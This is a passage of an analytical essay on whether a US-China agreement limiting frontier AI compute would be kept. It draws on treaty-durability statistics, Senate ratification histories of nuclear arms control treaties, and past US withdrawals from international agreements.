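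Respondents also give their opinion minutes after reading a short, undisputed account. Trager and Vavreck acknowledge that in real politics the opposition and the media would influence how people understood the president's actions. Approval is also only a rough guide to votes, because someone who disapproves of leaving an AI agreement may still vote for the president over taxes or abortion.

The crisis experiments also have the same president make and break the promise, but a successor could easily be the one to end an AI agreement. These results should therefore raise Beijing's estimate of American compliance only slightly, and mainly for the term of the president who signs. Stronger evidence might come from an experiment in which a new president abandons a predecessor's compute limit shortly after inspectors report that China is complying with it.

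## Statistical studies: which agreements last and which states keep them

Survey experiments test reactions to hypothetical broken promises, but researchers have also used records of thousands of real government agreements to study which kinds last and which kinds of government keep them. Few of these agreements resemble a limit on AI, so the results are better for judging which of two promises is more likely to be kept than for estimating the probability that either will be.

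### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

A president who wanted a binding AI agreement would have to decide whether a treaty was worth the effort of winning 67 Senate votes. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared the lifespans of 7,966 U.S. agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. About 5% were Article II treaties. The rest were executive agreements, mostly congressional-executive agreements that relied on authority Congress had granted beforehand. Nyarko treated an agreement as having ended when it disappeared from the State Department's annual list of agreements in force.

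Only a fifth of the agreements had ended by 2012. Those had lasted 7.3 years on average, but that is a poor guide to agreements in general because it leaves out all the survivors. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends with most patients still alive, includes them. For each year after signing, researchers calculate what share of the agreements in force at the start of the year ended during it. An agreement signed in 2005 and still in force in 2012 counts as seven years of survival and then drops out of the calculation. If 98% of agreements survive their first year and 97% of those survive their second, the chance of surviving both is 95%.

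Nyarko's main model assumes that being a treaty multiplies the yearly risk of ending by the same factor throughout an agreement's life. Treaties might last longer only because of their subjects, so he adjusted for subject, using 38 categories. He also adjusted for the president who signed, the partner country, whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress, and how much support the president could expect in the Senate. Treaties lasted longer in every version of the model.

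For a typical agreement (here, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan), the estimated chance of ending within 30 years was about 14% if it was a treaty and 40% if it was an executive agreement. Spread evenly over the 30 years, the risk is about 0.5% a year for the treaty and 1.7% for the executive agreement. Nyarko also gives figures of 15% and 50%, but these are cumulative hazards, which add up the yearly risks and so overstate the chance of ending when the risks are large.

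The State Department's list doesn't separate congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements, and the sole executive agreements might have lowered the average for executive agreements overall. Earlier studies had put sole executive agreements at 5% to 6% of the total. Nyarko therefore excluded the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements, treating them all as sole executive agreements, and the treaties still lasted longer.

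Nyarko's preferred explanation is that treaties are hard to get. A president who doesn't intend to keep a promise won't spend months courting senators for it, so choosing a treaty signals sincerity. If he is right, treaty status should reduce the yearly risk more when the president has little support in the Senate. It did, but only slightly, cutting the risk by 73% when support was low and by 69% when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because the Senate was close to evenly split for most of the period.

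### Agreements that were meant to end

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. The United States and Taiwan made four food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, changing the quantities and commodities each time. A count like Nyarko's would record these as four failures, even though the two governments had cooperated for a decade. Among 76 American agreements in her data, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have an end date.

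The same problem affects arms control. START I, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, counts as ended in Nyarko's data because it expired under its own terms in December 2009. The United States and Russia then replaced it with New START.

End dates could account for the whole gap. Suppose executive agreements were otherwise as durable as treaties, with a 14% chance of ending within 30 years, but 30% of them carried end dates within that period and no treaties did. About 40% of the executive agreements would then have ended, which is what Nyarko estimated. The 30% figure is hypothetical but plausible, since Koremenos reports that most international agreements are designed to last a limited time.

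She also argues that an end date can make a promise more credible. In the negotiations for the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected their exports to grow. A limited term let both sides sign, because each could accept the quotas for a few years and then renegotiate. By 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

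Washington and Beijing would be in a similar position if neither knew who would be ahead in AI in five years, or what a given amount of compute could then do. Each might keep a three-year limit more readily than a permanent one. But every renewal would give a new president, or a Chinese leader who has changed his mind, a chance to leave without violating the agreement.

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that the State Department's list doesn't record why an agreement was removed. The United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have agreed on something better, and Beijing can learn much about American reliability only from an American withdrawal. An agreement can also stay on the list for decades after it becomes irrelevant, which Swaine calls a "zombie pact", or while one party is violating it, so data of this kind would not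 reveal a covert AI program.

Swaine also doubts the signalling explanation, because presidents don't always choose the form of an agreement. Senators, rather than the White House or Moscow, insisted on treaties for the SALT II nuclear agreement of 1979 and the 2002 agreement with Russia on nuclear reductions. When the Senate forces a president to seek the 67 votes a treaty needs, seeking them doesn't show that the president is especially sincere.

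Nyarko has shown that Article II treaties last longer, but not that Senate approval is the reason. Beijing should still raise its estimate of American compliance if the Senate approves an AI treaty, because approval takes 67 votes and neither party holds close to that many seats. Many senators from the next president's party, whichever party that is, would therefore have supported the deal.

Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"*, notes that congressional-executive agreements may last about as long as treaties if Congress approves them after the negotiations, while those made under standing authority tend to expire sooner. This finding is tentative because Congress has approved few agreements after negotiations. But it suggests that Beijing should care more about whether Congress voted on the actual text than about whether the Senate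 met the two-thirds threshold.

### Broken alliances and new leaders

Nyarko's data show when agreements ended, but not whether states complied with them. Alliances offer a better test of compliance because a war shows whether allies keep their commitments. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944. States were more likely to break them if their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed. Non-democracies and major powers also broke them more often, and Leeds argues that both lose less by doing so.

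China and the United States are both major powers, so each should lower its estimate of how likely the other is to keep an agreement. Washington should lower its estimate further because China is not a democracy. The finding about changes in power is bad news for both, because an AI agreement would regulate a technology that could shift the balance of power between them. In Fearon's model, such a shift prevents the rising state from committing to an even split.

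The 75% figure shouldn't be applied to AI, though. An aggressor would rather attack a country whose allies look unreliable, so wars probably test weaker alliances more often than strong ones, and an alliance that deters every attack is never tested. Keeping an alliance also means doing something expensive and dangerous on a rare occasion, in full view, whereas keeping an AI limit means resisting temptation every day, perhaps with nobody watching. And all the cases in this study predate both nuclear weapons and the People's Republic of China.

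Beijing's most obvious worry about an American promise is the next election. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) tested whether governments are more likely to abandon alliances early when a new leader has different domestic backers, as when a party supported by trade unions replaces one supported by business. This kind of change made non-democracies more likely to do so but had no such effect in democracies.

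Research on other areas of policy mostly agrees. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader greatly increased the risk of a World Trade Organization dispute in autocracies but not in democracies, where it may even have reduced the risk. The general conclusion of Mattes and Leeds's later book on leadership change and foreign policy is that democracies' foreign policies are more stable than people assume. IGCC (2023), a University of California institute on conflict and cooperation, discussed the book in an interview about the turn from Obama to Trump to Biden.

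Trade policy was an exception in the book, because new leaders with different backers brought more change to it in democracies as well as in autocracies. An AI limit may resemble a tariff more than an alliance in this respect, since it imposes large and obvious costs on particular companies, which can back a candidate who promises to lift the limit.

This research should make Chinese officials somewhat less pessimistic if they assume that every new president will abandon the last one's agreements. It shouldn't change their view much, because an average over many democracies can hide one whose parties have moved unusually far apart. For American officials, the research implies that the time to worry is when Xi Jinping is succeeded. China changes leaders so rarely that an agreement could run for years without facing this risk, and a good record under Xi would be weak evidence of what the next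 leader would do.

### Do treaties change behaviour?

Democracies may keep more of their commitments partly because they make less demanding ones. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders foresee how much breaking an alliance would hurt them, so they design alliances they expect to honour, which may mean limited or flexible obligations. An American president who reasoned the same way about AI might offer a loosely worded pledge on deployment, which would be easy to keep, instead of a ceiling on training.

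In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments usually comply with the agreements they sign, but also tend to sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" if it required a large departure from what a state would otherwise do. Deep agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat and therefore need stronger enforcement, so states' good record on shallow agreements is weak evidence of how well they will comply with deep ones.

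A compute ceiling could be deep or shallow. If the two governments banned only training runs larger than any lab was planning, both would comply perfectly, but neither would learn anything from the other's compliance. The 2025 draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have been about as deep as an agreement can get, because DeepSeek had already used more than that. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise may be relatively shallow, if neither military had intended otherwise.

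Most of the agreements in Nyarko's data are probably shallow by this standard, and a postal arrangement counts as much as a nuclear treaty. The data leave out secret agreements and stop in 2012. They also can't show whether an agreement lasted because the parties were serious about it or because it required little of them. Koremenos observes that the United States has ratified human rights treaties of unlimited duration whose terms are so vague that they require little change, while the short-lived coffee agreements arguably required more.

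Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about whether a treaty changes what governments do or is signed mainly by governments that would have complied anyway. Both studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Simmons reported in 2000 that governments that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments were the most inclined to comply in the first place. Once she adjusted for whatever led them to sign, the promise itself seemed to have little effect, so she described the treaty as screening states more than constraining them.

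Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year by comparing signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand, and they found that the promise did reduce restrictions. But governments that look similar can have quite different intentions, and von Stein's adjustment for hidden differences depends on assumptions that nobody can check directly. A modest constraining effect is plausible, but the evidence comes from currency rules, where the stakes are much lower than in a race for superintelligence because a government that is cheated loses only some trade.

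Screening would still be useful to a rival. If an American president already means to comply, Beijing only needs to know that. But signing separates sincere governments from insincere ones only if it takes political effort. A president needs a great deal to win over 67 senators, while Xi needs very little to get the Standing Committee's approval, so Washington should learn less from a Chinese ratification than Beijing learns from an American one. Washington would learn more if China let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to do.

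Screening also reveals only what a government intends when it signs, which tells a rival little about that government's successors.

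## Case histories: how arms control treaties fared in the US Senate

Nyarko's data cover only treaties that the Senate approved. An AI treaty with China would first need that approval, and the closest precedents are the arms control treaties of the past 60 years.

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Absences change this only slightly. When 97 senators vote, 65 are enough to approve a treaty and 33 can block it.

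Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027, including two senators who caucus with the party, and Republicans will have 44 (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). An AI treaty supported by every Democrat would still need the votes of 11 Republicans, a quarter of them. A treaty signed by Donald Trump would need 23 Democrats even if every Republican supported it.

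Past votes suggest that winning a quarter of Republican senators is possible but not assured. In 2010, about 32% of voting Republicans supported New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia. The same share of 44 Republicans would be 14 senators, enough for approval. In 1999, only 7% supported a ban on nuclear tests, and that share of 44 would be three senators, too few for approval.

### Why a dove pays more

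Survey experiments suggest that hawkish presidents can more easily persuade voters to support peace. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can also get arms control treaties approved, but must make larger concessions to senators in return for their votes. Such concessions, called the ratification premium, are usually extra defence spending.

In their model, the president and a few specialists in Congress know whether the rival will comply with a treaty, but most senators don't. Each politician values what the country has left to spend on civilian life, plus its share of some contested international good, such as influence. The formula is (1 − m) + γ × m/(m + f), where m and f are the shares of resources that the United States and its rival spend on their militaries, and γ is the weight the politician gives to the contested good. Hawks have a higher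 γ.

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose the United States spends 16% and Russia 9%, and a treaty would cut these to 10% and 4%. If Russia cheats, it stays at 9%. With a γ of 1 for a typical senator and 0.49 for a dovish president, the payoffs are as follows.

| | No treaty | Treaty, Russia complies | Treaty, Russia cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1.480 | 1.614 | 1.426 |
| Dovish president | 1.154 | 1.250 | 1.158 |

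The president does slightly better with the treaty even if Russia cheats, because he wanted to spend less on the military anyway. His signature is therefore no evidence that Russia will comply, and the senator should vote yes only if she already thought the chance of compliance was at least 29%. A president with the senator's γ would lose by signing a treaty that Russia meant to break, so his signature would be good evidence that the treaty was safe.

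A dove can get around this by winning the endorsement of a specialist whom other senators trust and who is at least as hawkish as they are. The specialist may want something in return. Suppose she has the senator's γ but also gains 0.2 from denying the president a political victory. She would then need a side payment worth about 0.07 to endorse a treaty that Russia will keep, and about 0.25 to endorse one that it will break. If her colleagues see her accept 0.1, they can infer that she expects Russia to comply. Her endorsement can therefore be informative even when everyone knows the president gave her a side payment, as long as they also know how large it was.

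Kreps and colleagues use a formal model to show that a more dovish president proposes deeper cuts and makes larger concessions to win the endorsement. Like a hawkish senator, a partisan senator who wants the president to fail also requires larger concessions. If the senator demands too much, the president may prefer to risk a vote without the endorsement, or to avoid the Senate by using an executive agreement.

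An endorsement can reassure people only if the endorser is well informed, which is a less safe assumption for AI than for missiles. American intelligence might not know whether China was complying, and the companies may understand the technology better than the president does.

### Two pairs of nuclear treaties

Kreps and colleagues test the argument by comparing a Republican president with a Democratic one in each of two periods.

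| Agreement | President | Result in the Senate | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber, which Nixon wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (D) | Withdrawn without a vote | Defence budget growth of about 4%, up from 3% |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | Almost nothing |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation |

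SALT I consisted of a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on building new missile launchers. Nixon submitted the freeze to both houses as an executive agreement, and it passed the House by 329 to 7. Democrats held 55 Senate seats, nearly the same majority Trump will face in 2027. Nixon made his main concessions to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who wanted new weapons in exchange for their support. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had promised them only what it was "determined to do anyway". Henry Jackson, the leading Democratic hawk, settled for a resolution demanding equal limits in the next agreement.

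Jimmy Carter had a much harder time with SALT II. He had cancelled the B-1 and spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons altogether, so senators had reason to think he would accept a bad deal. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, who was planning to run for president, also opposed it. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat respected on military matters, who asked for real growth of 4% to 5% in the defence budget. Carter resisted for months, and three other senators warned him that building weapons the treaty didn't cover would violate its spirit. In December 1979 he announced an increase of about 4%.

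By then a row over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings, and Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage. Two weeks after Carter's announcement, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on ratification. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August. That can't be tested, but the delay plainly hurt the treaty's chances. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if a crisis over Taiwan broke out after signing but before the Senate voted, even if China's data centres complied with its terms.

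Bush's treaty with Russia, SORT, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and included no inspections of its own. John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but senators rejected his attempt to strengthen it by 50 votes to 45. No senator then voted against the treaty, since Democrats preferred a modest agreement to none.

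New START had a slightly lower limit of 1,550 warheads and a proper inspection system, yet Barack Obama had to fight for it. His administration contacted Jon Kyl, the leading Republican on nuclear weapons, at least 30 times. It promised $80 billion to modernise the arsenal when it submitted the treaty and added more than $4 billion after Republicans did well in the 2010 elections. Kyl opposed the treaty anyway. Obama kept the funding offer and won the endorsement of another Republican senator, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and of secretaries of state from the previous five Republican administrations. Thirteen Republican senators voted for the treaty.

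Four treaties can't show that the president's reputation made the difference. Democrats and Republicans were further apart in 2010 than in 2002, and the 2010 treaty's new inspection system gave senators more to object to. In 1963 another Democrat, John F. Kennedy, won the votes of about three-quarters of Republican senators for a partial ban on nuclear tests. The model also treats partisanship and hawkishness as interchangeable, so it can be made to fit almost any difficult vote after the fact. The cases are better evidence that side payments work, since Carter came close to winning approval with them and Obama succeeded.

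### The test ban's defeat

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal first with other agreements he disliked. Democrats demanded a vote.

Meanwhile, Kyl and a few colleagues had quietly found more than the 34 opponents they needed. At the end of September 1999, the majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote within two weeks, and the Democrats accepted without the votes to win. Committees squeezed their hearings into a few days. When Clinton saw that he would lose, he asked for a delay, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. But changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few Republicans refused to give it. On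 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Only four of the 55 Republicans supported it.

The haste explains the timing of the vote better than its result, because many opponents had serious objections. One was that the United States couldn't verify compliance. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, a fraction of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Russia or China might learn something useful from smaller tests, or muffle a larger one by detonating it in an underground cavern. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would have limited military value, and that without the treaty both countries could test as much as they liked.

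Senators also worried that the American arsenal would become unreliable without testing. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was relying on computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check that its ageing warheads still worked. In 1999, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories supported this program but could not promise that it would succeed. The laboratories have since certified the arsenal for more than two decades without a nuclear test.

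Clinton had tried to win support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by committing about $4.5 billion a year to the nuclear weapons laboratories, and he had the backing of the Joint Chiefs. But he had no Republican endorser of Sam Nunn's or Bob Corker's standing. Richard Lugar, the Republican most associated with arms control, announced that he would vote no, which gave less informed Republicans little reason to support the treaty. Six former defence secretaries also opposed it.

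Both objections would be harder to answer for an AI treaty. Small clusters of chips are difficult to find, and better algorithms keep making small training runs more useful, whereas a tiny nuclear test is about as useful today as it was in 1999. Senators would also ask whether the United States could keep its cyber defences and military systems up to date if its companies stopped training better models, and nobody has decades of experience to draw on in answering either objection.

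The defeat also shows Beijing that an American signature means little without the Senate's consent. China signed the test ban on the same day as the United States and has not ratified it either.

### A treaty the chemical industry wanted

Two years earlier, in April 1997, the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. The treaty bans chemical weapons and opens private chemical plants to international inspectors. All 26 opponents were Republicans, but 29 Republicans voted yes.

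The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a treaty that regulates a large civilian industry, and the industry supported it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the country's industrial chemicals, had advised American negotiators for years. Its members hosted trial inspections and helped shape the rules for protecting trade secrets. When opponents warned that inspections would burden business, the association could respond more credibly than the White House.

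The firms had good commercial reasons to support the convention. They didn't sell nerve gas and wouldn't have to give up any important product. The convention restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the association estimated that this could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined, so senators who wanted to avoid those losses had to act quickly. The Senate voted five days before the deadline.

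Frontier labs would be in a different position because an AI treaty would target their main product. A treaty between the United States and China also couldn't take effect without US ratification, so American companies would lose nothing if the Senate didn't act. Negotiators could recreate some of the pressure to ratify by first agreeing with other countries to restrict trade in chips or AI services with non-members. But the United States would be hard to exclude because it designs most advanced chips.

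Clinton still had to bargain with Republicans to get the convention ratified, even though industry supported it and George H. W. Bush's administration had negotiated and signed it. Helms let it reach the floor after Clinton agreed to reorganise the State Department along lines Helms favoured. Bob Dole, who had opposed it as the Republican presidential candidate in 1996, endorsed it the day before the vote. Lott supported it after Clinton promised to consider withdrawing from the convention if other members misused it to spread chemical technology.

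The Senate also attached 28 conditions, one of which forbids inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. The convention's implementing law, which Congress did not pass until October 1998, lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Concessions like these are worse for the other parties than extra submarines because they weaken verification. If the Senate gave the president a similar right to keep Chinese inspectors out of American data centres, Beijing would have to lower its estimate of American compliance just as the treaty took effect.

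### What an AI treaty might cost

In September 2026, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate an AI agreement with China. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI and compared the task with nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, also calls for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". Sanders (2026), the Vermont independent, went further and called for a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

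But most Senate Democrats didn't sign the letter, and some of the party's leaders were pressing Trump to be tougher on China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer accused him of giving Beijing the technology it needed to win the AI race. Ron Wyden said that China had broken nearly every trade promise it had made. Neither was talking about an AI treaty, but senators who agree with Wyden will want strong evidence that China would keep one.

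Republican senators mostly talked about staying ahead. Steve Daines of Montana welcomed the talks between Trump and Xi but also said, "It's very important that we continue to lead" (IANS, *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, 2026). At a hearing in June, members of both parties had supported keeping the American lead (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). Josh Hawley of Missouri, a fierce critic of both China and the AI companies, was pushing with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). That bill concerns domestic rules, so a senator could support it and still oppose Chinese inspections of American companies.

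The right endorser would depend on the president. A Democrat would need a Republican known for toughness on China and knowledgeable about defence or AI. Hawley might persuade colleagues who distrust the companies, while Roger Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee in 2026, might persuade those who care more about the military. Trump might lack the advantage Nixon had as a Republican, because Schumer's criticism suggests that many Democrats see Trump as too eager for a deal with Xi. He could therefore need a Democratic endorser, such as Schumer or Andy Kim of New Jersey, who co-sponsored a bill to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

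Chip controls would be an obvious concession to offer such senators. A bill by the Republican Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to carry location trackers, which could also help inspectors find undeclared data centres. A House committee passed a similar bill by 42 votes to 0. But Beijing objects to these measures and might demand looser controls in return for an agreement. Republicans had also agreed to put both the tracking and the equipment bills into the annual defence bill. If Congress passes them there, no president can offer them in exchange for a treaty.

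Money for military AI would be the closest equivalent of Nixon's submarines, but it could defeat the purpose of the treaty. New START's limit on warheads still held after Obama promised to modernise the arsenal. But a chip bought for the Pentagon can train the same models as a chip bought for OpenAI. A military data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, exempted from inspection to win a few senators' votes, could reach the 2025 draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, according to Kreps and colleagues, but Beijing would have good reason to object to spending on military AI.

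Energy projects might appeal to senators from states that produce oil, gas or coal. But Kreps and colleagues think that payments unrelated to defence work badly, because anyone who endorses the treaty has to argue that the whole package keeps the country safe. New power stations would also make it easier to expand data centres quickly if the treaty collapsed. That would reassure Americans who fear Chinese cheating, but give China more reason to fear that the United States would leave.

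Ships, munitions and missile defences would be safer to offer. Wicker has long argued for a much larger defence budget, and his state, Mississippi, builds warships. China would dislike a bigger American navy and might build more ships in response, but neither side would gain compute it could use to break the AI limit.

A president might still have to concede more to get an AI treaty through the Senate than Obama did for his arms control treaty. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups get involved in nuclear arms control, while in areas such as trade the president has to satisfy many more people. AI looks more like trade. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, was already lobbying against Cotton's tracking bill, even though it would not stop any training runs.

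## The record of US withdrawals and policy reversals after elections

Presidents need the Senate's consent to join a treaty, but they have been leaving treaties without it for more than a century. The Constitution has a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) finds that in the nineteenth century the executive and legislative branches usually shared the decision to end a treaty. That began to change in 1899, when William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own.

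Beijing has gained from the president's power to end treaties without Congress's approval. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter recognised the People's Republic of China and announced that he would end the American defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. They won in the trial court and lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter could end the treaty on his own.

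| Agreement | How the United States joined | Notice required | Who left, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Article II treaty | Six months | George W. Bush, June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Article II treaty | Six months | Donald Trump, August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty | Six months | Trump, November 2020 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | None | Trump, May 2018 |
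| Paris Agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | One year, after a three-year bar | Trump, November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | One year | Trump, January 2026 |

### Three ratified treaties

The ABM Treaty was the half of SALT I that limited missile defences. Its Article XV had the same "extraordinary events" exit clause as the 2025 draft AI agreement. Bush gave notice in December 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) records that he did not accuse Russia of cheating. He said that terrorists and other states were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some of those states were developing long-range missiles, and that the United States needed defences the treaty banned.

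George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking either house of Congress for approval. Thirty-two members of the House sued two days before the withdrawal took effect, and a federal judge dismissed the case, partly because Congress as a body had never objected. Bush left the treaty because of what countries other than Russia were doing. An AI agreement between the United States and China could end the same way if a third country started building frontier models.

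The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and had an almost identical exit clause. Trump's main reason for leaving was a Russian cruise missile that American officials had judged a violation since 2014. He also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit. Some members of Congress objected to leaving, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to start developing a new missile.

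At a final meeting, Russia offered to put its missile on display. The Americans refused, because looking at a missile doesn't show how far it can fly. Inspectors in a data centre would have a similar problem, since they couldn't tell from the racks how many operations a training run had used. If Russia did cheat first, the US exit from the INF Treaty is weak evidence of American unreliability. Beijing might worry more about how to prove its innocence if Washington accused it.

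The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Article XV required six months' notice to withdraw but did not require a member to cite extraordinary events. The Trump administration said Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and had refused one over a military exercise.

A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving the other members of the Open Skies Treaty notice of withdrawal. Trump gave that notice on 22 May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) that the law was unconstitutional because only the president may carry out a treaty's exit clause.

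*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) points out that skipping those 120 days ensured the exit would be complete before the next presidential term. It took effect on 22 November, after Trump had lost to Joe Biden. If the administration had told Congress in May and then waited the 120 days before giving notice, the exit would have taken effect in March 2021, and Biden could have cancelled it. Biden had criticised the withdrawal, but once in office he decided not to rejoin.

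### Deals the Senate never approved

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* explains that Trump could leave the deal and reimpose the sanctions on his own authority because Congress had let the president choose whether to waive them.

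Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected to the deal itself, because some of the limits would expire and it didn't cover missiles. Inspection reports that show compliance may make it harder for a president to invent an excuse for leaving, but they don't help much against one who campaigned against the deal. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year after the withdrawal, and Biden failed to revive the deal.

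The Paris Agreement on climate change was harder to leave. Article 28 barred any notice of withdrawal for three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal then required a year's notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit became final only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden rejoined, and the United States was out for 107 days. The delay prolonged American membership but did much less to protect American climate policy, since Trump had stopped working towards the country's emissions target in 2017. The three-year bar had expired by the time he returned to office in 2025, so the second exit took a year.

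Koh argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that Congress should take part even in decisions to leave agreements like these two, though courts have never required its participation.

Ratification doesn't prevent withdrawal, but it may delay it. After the three treaties took effect, new presidents inherited them 13 times and withdrew three times. New presidents inherited the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement three times, counting both American entries into Paris, and withdrew every time. Republican presidents had signed all three treaties, so Bush's and Trump's withdrawals from them weren't simply one party undoing the other's work.

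This sample is tiny and includes only agreements that ended, which makes both kinds look more fragile than they are. Trump was also responsible for five of the six exits. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in Nyarko's much larger dataset. Beijing should expect a ratified AI treaty to have a fair chance of surviving the next election and should be much less confident about a joint statement. But it shouldn't expect a treaty to last 30 years, because the spread of missile technology that Bush cited took decades, and AI could change as much within one presidential term.

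### New START and the missing reply

An agreement with an end date can lapse without anyone withdrawing. In 2021, Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on their strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

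Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China has little reason to accept one, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

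A president can let a short-term agreement lapse just by not answering a letter, and a three-year AI limit would come up for renewal in almost every presidential term.

### How much notice is enough?

Negotiators could try to write a better exit clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the ABM Treaty, New START and the Paris Agreement. None sets criteria for when the treaty should end, such as a level of safety at which its limits would no longer be needed. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can leave before the goal has been met.

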